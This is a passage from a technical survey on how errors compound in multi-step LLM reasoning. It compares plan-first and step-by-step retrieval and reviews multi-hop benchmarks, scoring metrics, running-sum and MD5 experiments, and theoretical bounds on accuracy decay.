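# How errors spread in multi-step LLM reasoning, and whether parsing a question once makes it worse than step-by-step retrieval

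## Multi-step questions and two ways to answer them

A multi-hop question requires two or more facts, at least one of which can be looked up only after finding another. Each lookup or inference is a hop. When a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answers such a question, a mistake at one step can cause or worsen mistakes at later steps. This is called error propagation. There are two broad kinds of system for answering multi-hop questions. One makes a complete plan from the question before searching, then carries it out. The other decides what to look up next after reading the results of the last search. Researchers disagree about which kind lets an early mistake do more damage.

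A good example comes from the set of test questions that Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues built in *MuSiQue* (2021). It asks for the place from which Greyhound buses depart in the city where the performer of *Darlings* formed. Kang and Li (2026), in *DeFT-RAG*, set out the correct chain:

1. *Darlings* is an album by Kevin Drew.
2. Drew formed his band, Broken Social Scene, in Toronto.
3. Greyhound buses in Toronto leave from the Toronto Coach Terminal.

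Kevin Drew and Toronto are bridge entities, meaning intermediate answers that the question never names and that the next hop depends on. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, used the term for Thom Yorke in a question about the birth date of Radiohead's singer and songwriter. The three facts together, or the passages that contain them, make up the evidence chain. (The third fact has since gone out of date. The terminal closed in July 2021 and Greyhound's Toronto buses now use the Union Station Bus Terminal, but the Coach Terminal is still the benchmark's answer.)

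Most systems for such questions use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which gives a language model passages from an external collection before it answers. In the simplest version, the answer is *a* = LLM(*Q*, *R*(*Q*, *C*)), where *Q* is the question, *C* is the collection, and *R* is a search that ranks passages by their similarity to *Q* and returns the top few. On the *Darlings* question, this search returns passages about greyhound dogs, a model of Greyhound coach and a person named Darling. The passages about Drew and Toronto rank low because the question mentions neither. Kang and Li found that one such search fetched the whole evidence chain for only 7 percent of three-hop MuSiQue questions.

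### The same question answered twice

A parse-once pipeline turns the question into a complete structured plan or query before it retrieves anything. For the *Darlings* question the plan might be:

1. Who performed *Darlings*?
2. In which city did [answer 1] form a band?
3. Where do Greyhound buses leave from in [answer 2]?

The pipeline searches for an answer to step 1, writes "Kevin Drew" into the blank in step 2 and searches again. It then writes "Toronto" into the blank in step 3 and searches a third time. The pipeline fills in the blanks but doesn't change the number of steps, their order or the rest of their wording.

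With adaptive retrieval, the system starts with only the first query. It searches for who performed *Darlings* and retrieves a passage about an album by Kevin Drew, co-founder of Broken Social Scene. It can then search for where Broken Social Scene formed. This query is more specific than the plan's step 2 because it includes the band's name, which the system didn't have before retrieving the passage. After each answer, the system either writes another query or stops.

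Suppose the first search goes wrong and the model picks Deadbeat Darling, a rock band that formed in New York City in 2006. The fixed plan puts that name into step 2 and finds New York, then puts New York into step 3 and finds the Port Authority Bus Terminal, where Greyhound's *Location Features* page lists a ticket counter. Steps 2 and 3 both handle their input correctly. A step-by-step system that accepts the same wrong name searches for where Deadbeat Darling formed, then for where Greyhound buses leave from in New York, and arrives at the same terminal.

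A wrong entity does the same harm in both designs if nothing prompts the model to check it. In the step-by-step system, the model sees the last result when it writes each new query, so it has a chance to catch the error. A passage about a band with a similar name is poor evidence for who performed *Darlings*, and the model could notice this and search again. A plan with no provision for revision doesn't allow that. Whether models do search again in such cases is an empirical question.

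Each design also has its own weakness. A planner that mistakes *Darlings* for the name of a band will write two steps: find the city where Darlings formed, then find its Greyhound station. This plan leaves out Drew, and better searching will not fix the omission. A step-by-step system may start with the same misreading, but the first passage about the album can correct it. However, a step-by-step system can lose track of the remaining steps, which a planner has written down. As the context fills with passages about bands, cities and bus stations, the model may stop a hop early, or overlook a fact it has already found and follow an irrelevant passage to another city.

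Kang and Li blame early plans, because a plan written before any answers are available has to rely on guesses about bridge entities, and one wrong guess or missing step causes errors in every later step. In *Reasoning in Trees*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead consider step-by-step loops highly susceptible to error propagation, because each decision is local and no explicit structure guides the overall process.

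Both sides see weaknesses in both designs. Kang and Li also list losing track of known facts as a fault of step-by-step systems, and Shi and colleagues concede that structured methods depend heavily on the quality of the initial decomposition. In *PAR²-RAG*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that step-by-step loops lock onto a poor early line of search and amplify the errors that follow, while plans made in advance fail to adapt when the evidence changes. All three papers use these diagnoses to motivate a new system. Kang and Li's writes one sub-question at a time, Shi and colleagues' builds a tree of sub-questions before retrieving anything, and Li, Wang and colleagues' searches broadly first and then refines in a loop. A better score for the new system does not by itself confirm the diagnosis, because each system also changes several other things. Testing the diagnosis requires an experiment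 that changes the timing of the plan and nothing else.

### Where the two designs sit among others

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval–Reasoning Processes for Multi-hop Question Answering*, surveyed the field and sorted systems by when they search relative to when they reason. They describe four patterns:

- Retrieve-then-read: the system fetches a fixed set of passages for the original question and hands them to the model once. The original RAG model of 2020 works this way.
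- Interleaved: the system alternates between reasoning and searching. Examples are Self-Ask, which prompts the model to pose follow-up questions, and IRCoT, which uses each new sentence of the model's reasoning as the next search query.
- Plan-then-execute: the system first writes out a decomposition of the question, then retrieves and answers according to it. Decomposed Prompting and PAR-RAG belong here.
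- Test-time search scaling: the system explores many candidate lines of reasoning and keeps the one that scores best, as in Tree-of-Thoughts. This costs the most computation.

Adaptive retrieval roughly corresponds to the interleaved pattern, and parse-once pipelines roughly correspond to plan-then-execute. Ji and colleagues place some systems in both categories. Some of their plan-then-execute systems take feedback from a verifier during execution, and if the plan can change in response, the system no longer parses the question only once. They also classify Beam Retrieval as plan-then-execute but describe it as expanding several candidate chains in parallel, which sounds more like search. They do not rank the patterns, and they treat comparisons across papers as only suggestive because the published results come from different search engines, models, prompts and budgets.

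The word "once" is confusing here because it can apply to three things. Parsing once means fixing the whole decomposition before the first search. Retrieving once means making a single call to the search index. Reasoning in one pass means producing the answer without working through intermediate steps. A system following the plan for the *Darlings* question parses once, but it searches three times and answers hop by hop.

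Experiments on one of these approaches can look like experiments on another. *Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) compares a "static" condition with an "adaptive" one on the GSM8K and MATH-500 mathematics problems. In the static condition, the system runs one search using the original problem as the query, puts the results at the top of the prompt and lets the model reason step by step. In the adaptive condition, the model can request a search whenever it identifies a gap in its knowledge, and the system pauses generation, runs the search and inserts the results. Neither condition has a plan, so the comparison bears on the value of searching during reasoning and isn't evidence for or against parsing a question once.

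Trivedi and colleagues tested a nearly opposite system, the Step Execution model. One network breaks the question into a graph of single-hop questions, and a second network answers them in order, substituting each answer into the questions that depend on it. The model parses the question only once, but it doesn't use a search engine because each question comes with 20 paragraphs.

| System | Full plan first? | Searches | Reasoning |
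|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest RAG | No | One | Usually one pass |
| Static condition in *Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs* | No | One | Step by step |
| Step Execution model of Trivedi and colleagues | Yes | None | Hop by hop |
| Fixed plan for *Darlings* | Yes | Three | Hop by hop |
| Adaptive retrieval for *Darlings* | No | As many as the model requests | Hop by hop |

### The test questions and how researchers score them

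Three benchmarks recur in this literature, and they differ in how much they can reveal about the dispute.

Crowd workers wrote HotpotQA's 112,779 questions while looking at pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs, and marked the sentences that support each answer. In the "distractor" setting, a system gets the two right paragraphs mixed with eight others. In the "full wiki" setting, it has to find them among the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles. Yang and colleagues classified 100 questions by hand and found that 42 required the reader to identify a bridge entity before making the second hop. Another 27 compared two entities, and 6 needed only one paragraph. A comparison question, such as whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more NBA teams, usually names both entities, so a planner has little to guess. Between the distractor and full wiki settings, the 2018 baseline's F1 score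 (explained below) fell from 59 to 30 on bridge questions, but only from 55 to 51 on comparison questions. An average over HotpotQA mixes questions where the timing of the plan could matter a lot with questions where it probably matters little.

*Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduces 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of 192,606 questions generated from templates using Wikipedia text and the structured database Wikidata. About 87,000 are "compositional" questions, such as who founded the company that distributed *La La Land*. About 58,000 are comparisons, and 40,000 combine the two types, for instance by asking which of two films has the director who was born first. The remaining 7,478 are "inference" questions, such as who Abraham Lincoln's maternal grandfather was. These put two hops (mother, then father) into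 one phrase, and as *ConRAG* (2026) points out, the wording gives no hint of the bridge. A planner has to break the phrase into steps by itself. Every question comes with its reasoning path as a set of triples, such as (Abraham Lincoln, mother, Nancy Hanks Lincoln), so researchers can check the path as well as the answer. Trivedi and colleagues argue that the questions are easy for large language models because they were generated from a limited set of hand-written rules.

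Their own benchmark, MuSiQue, is the strictest of the three about requiring every hop. They built its 24,814 questions, each with two to four hops, by combining single-hop questions from five older datasets. They wanted to exclude the kind of shortcut they had found in HotpotQA. For example, one HotpotQA question is about the satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. The paragraphs supplied with it mention only one person known for a satirical novel, so a system can answer without working out that the author is Kurt Vonnegut.

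Suppose a model gets each hop right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and can answer the last hop without the earlier answers with probability *r*. Working through all *k* hops succeeds with probability at most *p*^*k*, while the shortcut succeeds with probability up to *r*, regardless of *k*. With *p* = 0.9 and four hops, *p*^*k* is about 0.66, so a shortcut that works 70 percent of the time succeeds more often than the full chain. On such questions an early error may do no harm, and a study of error propagation would miss it. Trivedi and colleagues therefore hid the bridge entity in each candidate second question, trained models to answer it anyway, and discarded the questions on which the models did too well, which left only 26.5 percent of the second questions.

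MuSiQue also supplies the correct decomposition and intermediate answers for every question, so researchers can give a system the right plan and see what still goes wrong. Some questions have steps that don't depend on each other. One asks when the first establishment that McDonaldization is named after opened in the country where Horndean is located. A system can find McDonald's and England in either order, or at the same time, before it looks up the date.

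Exact match (EM) gives a point only if the system's answer is the same as a reference answer. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It equals 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where precision *P* is the share of the system's words that appear in the reference, and recall *R* is the share of the reference's words that appear in the system's answer. If the reference is "Toronto Coach Terminal", the answer "Toronto Coach Terminal on Bay Street" scores 0 on exact match and 0.67 on F1 (*P* = 0.5, *R* = 1). The wrong answer from the earlier example, "Port Authority Bus Terminal", scores 0.29 on F1 because it shares the word "Terminal".

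Model-judged accuracy avoids both oddities by asking a language model whether the answer agrees with the reference. The score depends on the judge, and Kang and Li had each of their two models grade the other's answers. The choice of measure can greatly change a system's score. In their tests with gpt-4o-mini, LightRAG, a retrieval system that tends to answer in full sentences, scored zero on exact match on all three benchmarks, while the judge accepted between 30 and 70 percent of its answers.

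All three measures evaluate only the final answer. Yang and colleagues added joint scores that also require the right supporting sentences, and Ho and colleagues extended these scores to cover the triples in the reasoning path. A joint score can reveal when a correct answer is based on the wrong evidence. Researchers still have to check the intermediate answers one by one to find the hop where the reasoning first went wrong.

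## A running-sum test of how errors compound when the plan is correct

A system can have the right plan for a multi-hop question and still get the answer wrong if it makes a mistake in carrying out a step. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured this kind of failure with a task in which little else can go wrong. They gave language models a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with an integer value between −99 and 99. In every turn they named one or more words (the keys), and the model had to look up their values, add them to its running total and report the new total. In one dictionary, *alarm* was worth 88, *coach* −31, *doubt* −64 and *cable* −32. With one key per turn, in that order, the correct totals are 88, 57, −7 and −39.

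The keys serve as the plan and the dictionary is in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to decide what to look up or know anything about the world. It only has to execute the plan by repeatedly finding a value and combining it with an earlier result. A parse-once pipeline has to do roughly the same once it has a correct plan. However, a wrong total doesn't change the next key, whereas a wrong performer of *Darlings* makes the next search look for the wrong band. The test therefore leaves out the most direct way an early mistake spoils a multi-hop answer.

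Suppose a model answers 67 instead of 57 after *coach*, and then 3 after *doubt*. The second total should be −7, but the model correctly subtracted 64 from its previous total (67 − 64 = 3). Step accuracy measures only whether the model updated its previous total correctly, so the *doubt* step counts as correct. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake so far, so this run counts as a failure from *coach* onward.

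### The formula for a constant error rate

If a model gets each step right with the same probability *p*, whatever happened before, and never repairs a mistake, it gets *t* steps right with probability *p*^*t*, just as with the hops of a MuSiQue question. To find how many steps it takes for success to drop to some level *s*, set *p*^*t* = *s* and take logarithms:

*t* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

Sinha and colleagues call this number the horizon length.

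| Step accuracy *p* | Steps until success falls to 80% | Steps until success falls to 50% | Success after 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 2 | about 7 | 65.6% |
| 0.99 | about 22 | about 69 | 96.1% |
| 0.999 | about 223 | about 693 | 99.6% |
| 0.9999 | about 2,231 | about 6,931 | 99.96% |

When *p* is close to 1, the 50 percent horizon is roughly 0.69/(1 − *p*), so a model that makes a tenth as many errors has a horizon ten times as long. Raising accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent has this effect but looks trivial on a single-step benchmark, which is the illusion in the paper's title. For multi-hop questions the last column matters more, since the benchmarks rarely go beyond four hops. A model that gets 99 percent of hops right still answers about 96 percent of four-hop questions correctly. Compounding alone seriously reduces accuracy on such questions only if single hops are fairly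 unreliable.

The exact rule for any chain is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(all *t* steps right) = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₜ

Here *q*ₖ is the chance that step *k* is right, given that every earlier step was right, so the steps need not be independent. The formula *p*^*t* assumes that all the *q*'s are equal, and using it to predict final answers also assumes that a mistake is never repaired. Sinha and colleagues took both assumptions from a 2023 talk by Yann LeCun and used them only for illustration. Neither holds well in practice, because some hops are harder than others, some questions are harder at every step, the prompt grows as the model works, and a model sometimes corrects itself.

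### What happened over many turns

Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, running each model 100 times with one key per turn. They told the models to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family were near-perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 percent task accuracy within 15 turns. A constant step accuracy of about 0.955 would produce that result, while a model with a constant 0.99 would take 69 turns to fall below 50 percent.

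First-turn accuracy somewhat overstates the models' ability because the total starts at zero, so the first answer is simply the value in the dictionary. From the second turn on, the model has to look up a value and add it to the total without writing anything down in between. Sinha and colleagues also tested the operations separately. Models were near-perfect at lookup alone and at adding two given integers, and their accuracy declined only slowly when they were given the integers and had to keep a running total. The difficulty seems to come from doing the lookup and keeping the total at the same time. Formatting caused a smaller share of the errors. Around a tenth of answers broke the required format, and Qwen3-8B did so more often because it tried to work out the sum in the space reserved for the answer.

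Larger models lasted many more turns, although small ones did about as well on the first turn. Step accuracy also fell as the turns went by. Because step accuracy doesn't penalize a wrong starting total, the fall means the models were making new mistakes at a higher rate, not just carrying old ones forward.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) found that the error rate depends heavily on the kind of step. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, worked through a ledger of 400 records, and for each one it wrote a counter, did a small addition and flagged any code it had seen before. The counter, which only goes up by one, was never wrong in 8,000 steps. Errors in recognising repeated codes rose from 0.19 percent per step in the first half of the ledger to 1.1 percent in the second, so a single *p* for this model would describe neither the counter nor the repeat check.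 Much of that rise came from codes last seen 150 or 300 records earlier, and from new codes that the model wrongly reported as repeats.

### Separating a long context from a bad one

As a run continues, the context (the text the model reads before each answer) gets longer and accumulates the model's own mistakes. To separate the effects of length and mistakes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, controlled what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If accuracy is lower than at the start even when the history has no errors, length is the likely cause. If accuracy at turn 100 drops further as the share of wrong answers rises, the mistakes must be responsible for the further drop, because the number of turns is the same in every condition.

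Sinha and colleagues found that the smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1, even with a fully correct history. Adding errors to the history lowered accuracy further, and more errors lowered it more. They call this second effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model makes more mistakes when its context already contains its own mistakes. The evidence for self-conditioning is stronger than the evidence that length alone lowers accuracy. The first turn is easy, and the totals typically reach several hundred by turn 100, so these differences could also explain part of the drop between the two turns.

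Increasing model size reduced only the loss of accuracy caused by length. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were near-perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy still declined as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from the ability to learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. On this account, a model trained to produce the most likely continuation will follow a list of wrong sums with another wrong sum, and larger models are better at picking up such patterns. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly.

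*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) similarly separates the effects of earlier errors and length in long written answers. It edited a model's own earlier statements to be right or wrong, and found that each factor lowered the accuracy of later statements.

Self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier mistakes make later ones more likely, is separate from the decay in *p*^*t*. Under task accuracy, a run fails at its first mistake, and every *q*ₖ in the exact product is conditional on a history without mistakes, so nothing a model does after its first mistake can lower that product. Self-conditioning therefore helps to explain why step accuracy falls over a long run, but it does not contribute to Qwen3-32B's drop below 50 percent task accuracy. It matters where a system could still reach the right answer after a mistake.

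### Why thinking models escaped, and how far that goes

Thinking models are trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before they answer. When Sinha and colleagues turned thinking on in the Qwen3 models, accuracy at turn 100 stayed level however much of the history was wrong, even when all of it was. The researchers suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, which may weaken the models' tendency to continue a pattern. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, which may make the models treat each turn more independently. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, the models did not refer back to their earlier answers.

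Other remedies helped less. Telling ordinary Gemma3 models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Prompting models to check their previous total helped Gemma3 in the early turns, but the checking filled up the context sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing from checking and sometimes made arithmetic errors in the check itself. Cutting the history down to the most recent turns did help, because the latest total contains everything a running sum needs, whereas a multi-hop question often needs earlier results too.

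The escape may also depend on the kind of error in the context. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two failed attempts at the problem they were about to solve, and told them to verify each attempt first. On 13 problems from the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, one failed attempt reduced Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 55 to 31 percent, GPT-5's from 88 to 82 percent, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 94 to 90 percent. On some other problem sets, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost no accuracy. The study picked problems that its reference models solved only some of the time, so the drops are probably larger than on an average problem. On most benchmarks, labelling the attempt as wrong in the prompt did not remove the effect.

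A search loop that has followed a wrong lead is closer to this situation than to the running sum, because its earlier mistakes concern the question the model is still trying to answer. A step-by-step system usually keeps its earlier queries and conclusions in its context. An executor that receives only "Where do Greyhound buses leave from in New York?" has no record of how the system chose New York, so it has less to condition on but also less chance of detecting the error. This gives some reason to expect self-conditioning to hurt step-by-step retrieval more than a fixed plan. But the running-sum evidence concerns turn 100, and a multi-hop question may need only three searches.

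Sinha and colleagues also looked for the effect outside their own task, in another group's annotations of failed agent runs. They judged that about 20 percent of the failures on GAIA (a benchmark of questions for assistants with tools), 33 percent on WebShop (a simulated shopping site) and 48 percent on ALFWorld (a text-based household simulation) resembled self-conditioning. They relied on written failure reports and had no altered histories to compare against, so these figures show at most that the pattern is common.

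### How far the models of 2025 could go in one turn

In a further test, Sinha and colleagues gave the model many keys at once and searched for the largest number that it could add up with at least 80 percent accuracy. Without written reasoning, no model managed more than six, including the largest. With thinking the results were:

| Model (2025) | Keys summed in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
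| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If GPT-5's step accuracy were constant, 2,176 steps at 80 percent would imply about one error in 9,750 steps.

These figures are out of date, and no one seems to have repeated the test on 2026 models. Later measurements use other tasks. *LongCoT* has 2,500 problems in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic. Each step is manageable, but the solver has to work out a path through a long network of dependent steps. The best models at its release, both since superseded, solved under 10 percent (GPT 5.2 scored 9.8 and Gemini 3 Pro 6.1). Because the problems require planning, the low scores may reflect planning errors as well as execution errors. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) is closer to the running sum, since the model follows the MD5 algorithm through 196 dependent tool calls.

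*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) tested a much longer task with a different set-up. Its system, MAKER, solved a Towers of Hanoi puzzle of over a million moves by splitting the work into tiny steps and having repeated model calls vote on each one. The error rate per step stayed about the same as the puzzle grew. To have even a 50 percent chance of completing a million steps correctly, a system must make fewer than one error per 1.4 million steps. Single model calls erred far more often than that, but voting reduced the error rate enough to solve the puzzle. The result suggests that error rates rise at least partly because the model does all the work in one long context.

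### Does the error rate rise or fall within a task?

Outside controlled tests, researchers usually see only whether a whole task succeeded. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the constant-rate model to data from METR, a research organisation that times humans on tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI agents. Under this model, an agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The task length for 80 percent success should be 0.32 times the length for 50 percent. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. Ord took the fit as a sign that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes.

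By 2026 Ord had changed position and concluded that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that such data cannot establish this either. Suppose step accuracy is 0.9 on half of all tasks and 0.99 on the other half. At the first step, 5.5 percent of runs fail. After 50 steps, nearly all the surviving runs are on the easier tasks, so only about 1 percent fail per step. The overall failure rate falls even though the rate on each task stays constant.

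Mixing easy and hard tasks can make success fall more slowly than *p*^*t*, but not faster. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found a faster fall in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three other models do repetitive tasks without tools, such as replacing every letter in a string with the next one. *p*^*t* did not fit any of their 19 curves of accuracy against length. Accuracy stayed high and then collapsed, at lengths between 7 and 344 depending on the model and task. Each prompt contained ten problems, so the full output was about ten times those lengths.

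Hou and colleagues infer that earlier steps affect the error rate of later ones, but their data fit equally well with a simpler explanation, that every step gets harder when the whole task is longer. Zhao tested this by giving two open reasoning models the same problem at two lengths and scoring only the steps that both versions shared. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the shared first steps. Longer lists in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the loss. So even *q*₁ depends on how much the model has to do afterwards, and step accuracy measured on single-hop questions may overestimate accuracy on the same hop inside a longer question.

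This also bears on two papers that attribute departures from *p*^*t* to correlated errors. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026) fits *p*^*N* to its results and warns that real accuracy must fall faster, because an error corrupts every step after it. But *p*^*N* already counts a run as failed at its first error, so corrupting later steps cannot lower accuracy further. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compares agents on short and long tasks. One model, Qwen3 30B, succeeded on 75.8 percent of short tasks and 22.2 percent of tasks about four times as long, below the 33 percent that 0.758^4 predicts. The average over all ten models fell less than predicted, from 76.3 to 50.5 percent, where the same calculation gives 34. The paper also reports that GLM-4.5 Air failed before completing its first subtask in 1 percent of short tasks and 25 percent of very long ones, and takes this as evidence of correlated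 errors. Zhao's explanation fits better, because those failures had no earlier subtask to correlate with.

The unit on the horizontal axis matters too. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) re-examines five papers that others cite as evidence of steep decay with length and argues that all five measured decay against something other than the number of words or tokens, such as the size of a multiplication or the time a human would need. The exponent in *p*^*t* has to count dependent steps, and a long passage may contain only one.

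### Theories that assume the decay they predict

Several papers offer a mathematical reason why errors must multiply. Gan, Liao and Liu (2025), in *Rethinking External Slow-Thinking*, describe what they call snowball errors. They distinguish the thought behind a reasoning step from the text that the model writes for it, and measure how much uncertainty about the thought remains after reading the text. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts remaining uncertainty into a minimum error rate. Their theorem is:

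P(error at step *l*) ≥ [*S*/(*l* − 1) − *b*] / log(*N* − 1)

*S* is the total information lost in the steps before *l*, *N* is the number of possible thoughts and *b* is a small correction. Because the formula divides *S* by the number of earlier steps, the bound rises only if the average loss per step rises, and stays flat if every step loses the same amount. Gan and colleagues assume that text and thought share less information at each successive step, which makes the bound rise. As evidence, they show that estimated information per token falls as responses to GSM8K mathematics problems get longer. This compares whole responses of different lengths and doesn't track the error rate from one step to the next.

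Gan and colleagues also assume, "for the convenience of subsequent analyses", that the chance of a correct step is proportional to *e*^(−*l*), up to a maximum of 1. Each step below that maximum is then 2.7 times less likely to be right than the one before. If only the first step is certain, the second succeeds 37 percent of the time and a five-step chain succeeds about once in 22,000 tries. They note that their later results hold under a looser assumption, but the steep decay is assumed rather than derived.

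Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound*, apply the same inequality to multi-hop questions that a model answers in one pass from supplied passages. Let *β* be the uncertainty about the answer given the question and passages, *C* the entropy of the model's output (roughly, how much information it can carry) and *M* the number of possible answers. Then accuracy *a* has to satisfy:

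*h*(*a*) + (1 − *a*) log(*M* − 1) ≥ *β* − *C*

The function *h* is the entropy of a yes-or-no event and equals zero when *a* = 1, so perfect accuracy is impossible whenever *β* exceeds *C*. This is a theorem, but its connection to hops rests on an assumption. Wan and colleagues assume that *β* = *β*₀ + *αLγ*^(*k*−1) for *k* hops and passages of length *L*, so the demand *β* grows exponentially with the number of hops when *γ* is greater than 1.

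The assumed formula for *β* conflicts with its definition. If the passages determine the answer, as they should in a fair test, no uncertainty remains, so *β* is zero and the theorem sets no limit. *β* also cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of possible answers, which is about 20 bits for a million candidates, yet the assumed formula grows without bound. Entropy measures missing information, but a multi-hop question with all its evidence supplied is hard because of the work needed to answer it. Wan and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B follow the predicted curves on synthetic questions of one to four hops. This supports the formula as a description of how accuracy falls, but the formula's link to the theorem is weak.

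The paper calculates the probability that a whole chain succeeds as the exact product of each step's probability of success, given that the earlier steps succeeded. If each step fails with probability at most *ε*, a chain of *n* steps succeeds with probability at least (1 − *ε*)^*n*. The paper presents this as a "compounding crisis", although the formula gives a guaranteed minimum for the probability of success. With *ε* = 0.02 and four steps, that minimum is about 92 percent.

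In *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) state their assumptions more openly. They hypothesize that an ideal model's accuracy decays exponentially, based on the assumption that each step succeeds independently at a fixed rate. If so, the chance of solving two unrelated problems in one prompt should equal the product of the chances of solving each alone. Most of the models they tested on 250 pairs of mathematics problems did not follow this rule.

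*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound on the chance that every step is correct, without assuming independence. It considers a system that tries each step up to *R* times and keeps the first result that passes a check. Let *ρ* be the highest chance that the check rejects an attempt and *α* the highest chance that an accepted result is wrong, both given a correct history. All *N* steps are then correct with probability at least [(1 − *ρ*^*R*)(1 − *α*)]^*N*. In the paper's example, with 100 steps, 12 tries per step, half of all attempts rejected and 1 accepted result in 5,000 wrong, this bound is over 95 percent. Extra tries reduce the chance of getting stuck but leave *α* unchanged, so a long chain stays reliable only if the check rarely accepts a mistake. The bound is a worst case, since a system that notices an accepted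 mistake later can do better.

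## Whether a model recovers after its first mistake

In the *p*^*t* baseline, the first mistake is final, and this is nearly true of some tasks. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* tests one such task, in which gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model OpenAI released in 2025, computes an MD5 hash one operation at a time. A hash is a short code that a fixed procedure derives from a text. Changing a single bit partway through MD5 scrambles the rest of the calculation, so any uncorrected mistake gives the wrong hash.

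### A hash computed in 196 steps

MD5 keeps four 32-bit numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and updates them over 64 rounds. In each round the model calls three tools. One returns the round's constants, one combines *b*, *c* and *d* into a value *f*, and one mixes *f* with the other numbers to produce the new *b*. The model then moves the old *d* to *a*, the old *c* to *d*, and the old *b* to *c*. Two calls to set up and two to finish bring the total to 2 + (3 × 64) + 2 = 196 calls. Ordinary code inside the tools does the arithmetic, so the model only has to call them in order and copy the right numbers from one call to the next.

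The researchers compared the model's calls with those in their own version of MD5, which gave the correct inputs for every call. After the first mismatch, the later calls mismatch too, even if the model copies perfectly from then on. To check whether the model had made any further mistakes, the researchers inserted the first error into the correct algorithm, ran everything else correctly and compared the resulting hash with the model's. If the two hashes matched, the model had made no other mistake. The researchers traced each failed run to a single original error, most often in moving the four numbers along, and none of these runs recovered. A wrong 32-bit number looks much like a right one, so nothing in the later results would prompt the model to recheck its earlier steps.

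The model produced 34 hashes through one hosting provider, and 21 of them (62 percent) were correct. If every call had the same chance *p* of being right, then *p*^196 = 0.62. This gives *p* ≈ 0.9976, or about one error in 410 calls.

That figure leaves out another 71 logged runs on the same provider that never produced a hash. In some, the model looped or stopped early, and others were development runs that the researchers aborted. Counting all 71 as failures would lower the success rate to 21 in 105, or 20 percent, and the implied step accuracy to about 0.992, or one error in 120 calls. The true figure probably lies between the two, because only the loops and early stops count against the model. Nearly half of the 71 runs ended within the first 24 calls, far more than a constant error rate would predict.

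Success depended most on whether the software returned the model's earlier reasoning to it at each turn. Without that reasoning, runs usually failed within 12 to 24 calls. Putting the same words in the model's visible messages, instead of the separate channel that gpt-oss uses for reasoning, did not help. The benefit of returning old reasoning complicates one explanation Sinha and colleagues gave for why thinking models escaped self-conditioning, which was that the software deletes that reasoning. In MD5, unlike the running sum, the model has to keep track of its place in the procedure.

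In a harder version, the researchers replaced the code inside the tools with a second copy of gpt-oss-120b. It did each calculation three times, and the first copy received the majority answer. If each attempt fails independently with probability *e*, at least two of three fail with probability 3*e*² − 2*e*³, so an error rate of 1 percent falls to about 0.03 percent. The second copy typically erred by subtracting the wrong multiple of 2^32 from a sum that was too large. It often caught this mistake by comparing sizes, and voting removed most of the remaining mistakes.

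Voting on the arithmetic could not correct a number that the first copy had copied wrongly. Some of the first copy's errors also followed a pattern. Seven long runs skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47, and no successful run did. Attempts that tend to make the same error are not independent, so voting would help less than the formula suggests.

### Planting a wrong step in a correct chain

A model has more opportunity to correct a mistake on an ordinary question than on a hash, because it can reread the question and rework a doubtful step. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) measured how often this happens in nine open models trained to reason at length, using 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that every model had solved. They cut each model's own correct reasoning at 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of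 its length, altered it there and had the same model continue eight times. The model counted as robust if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer.

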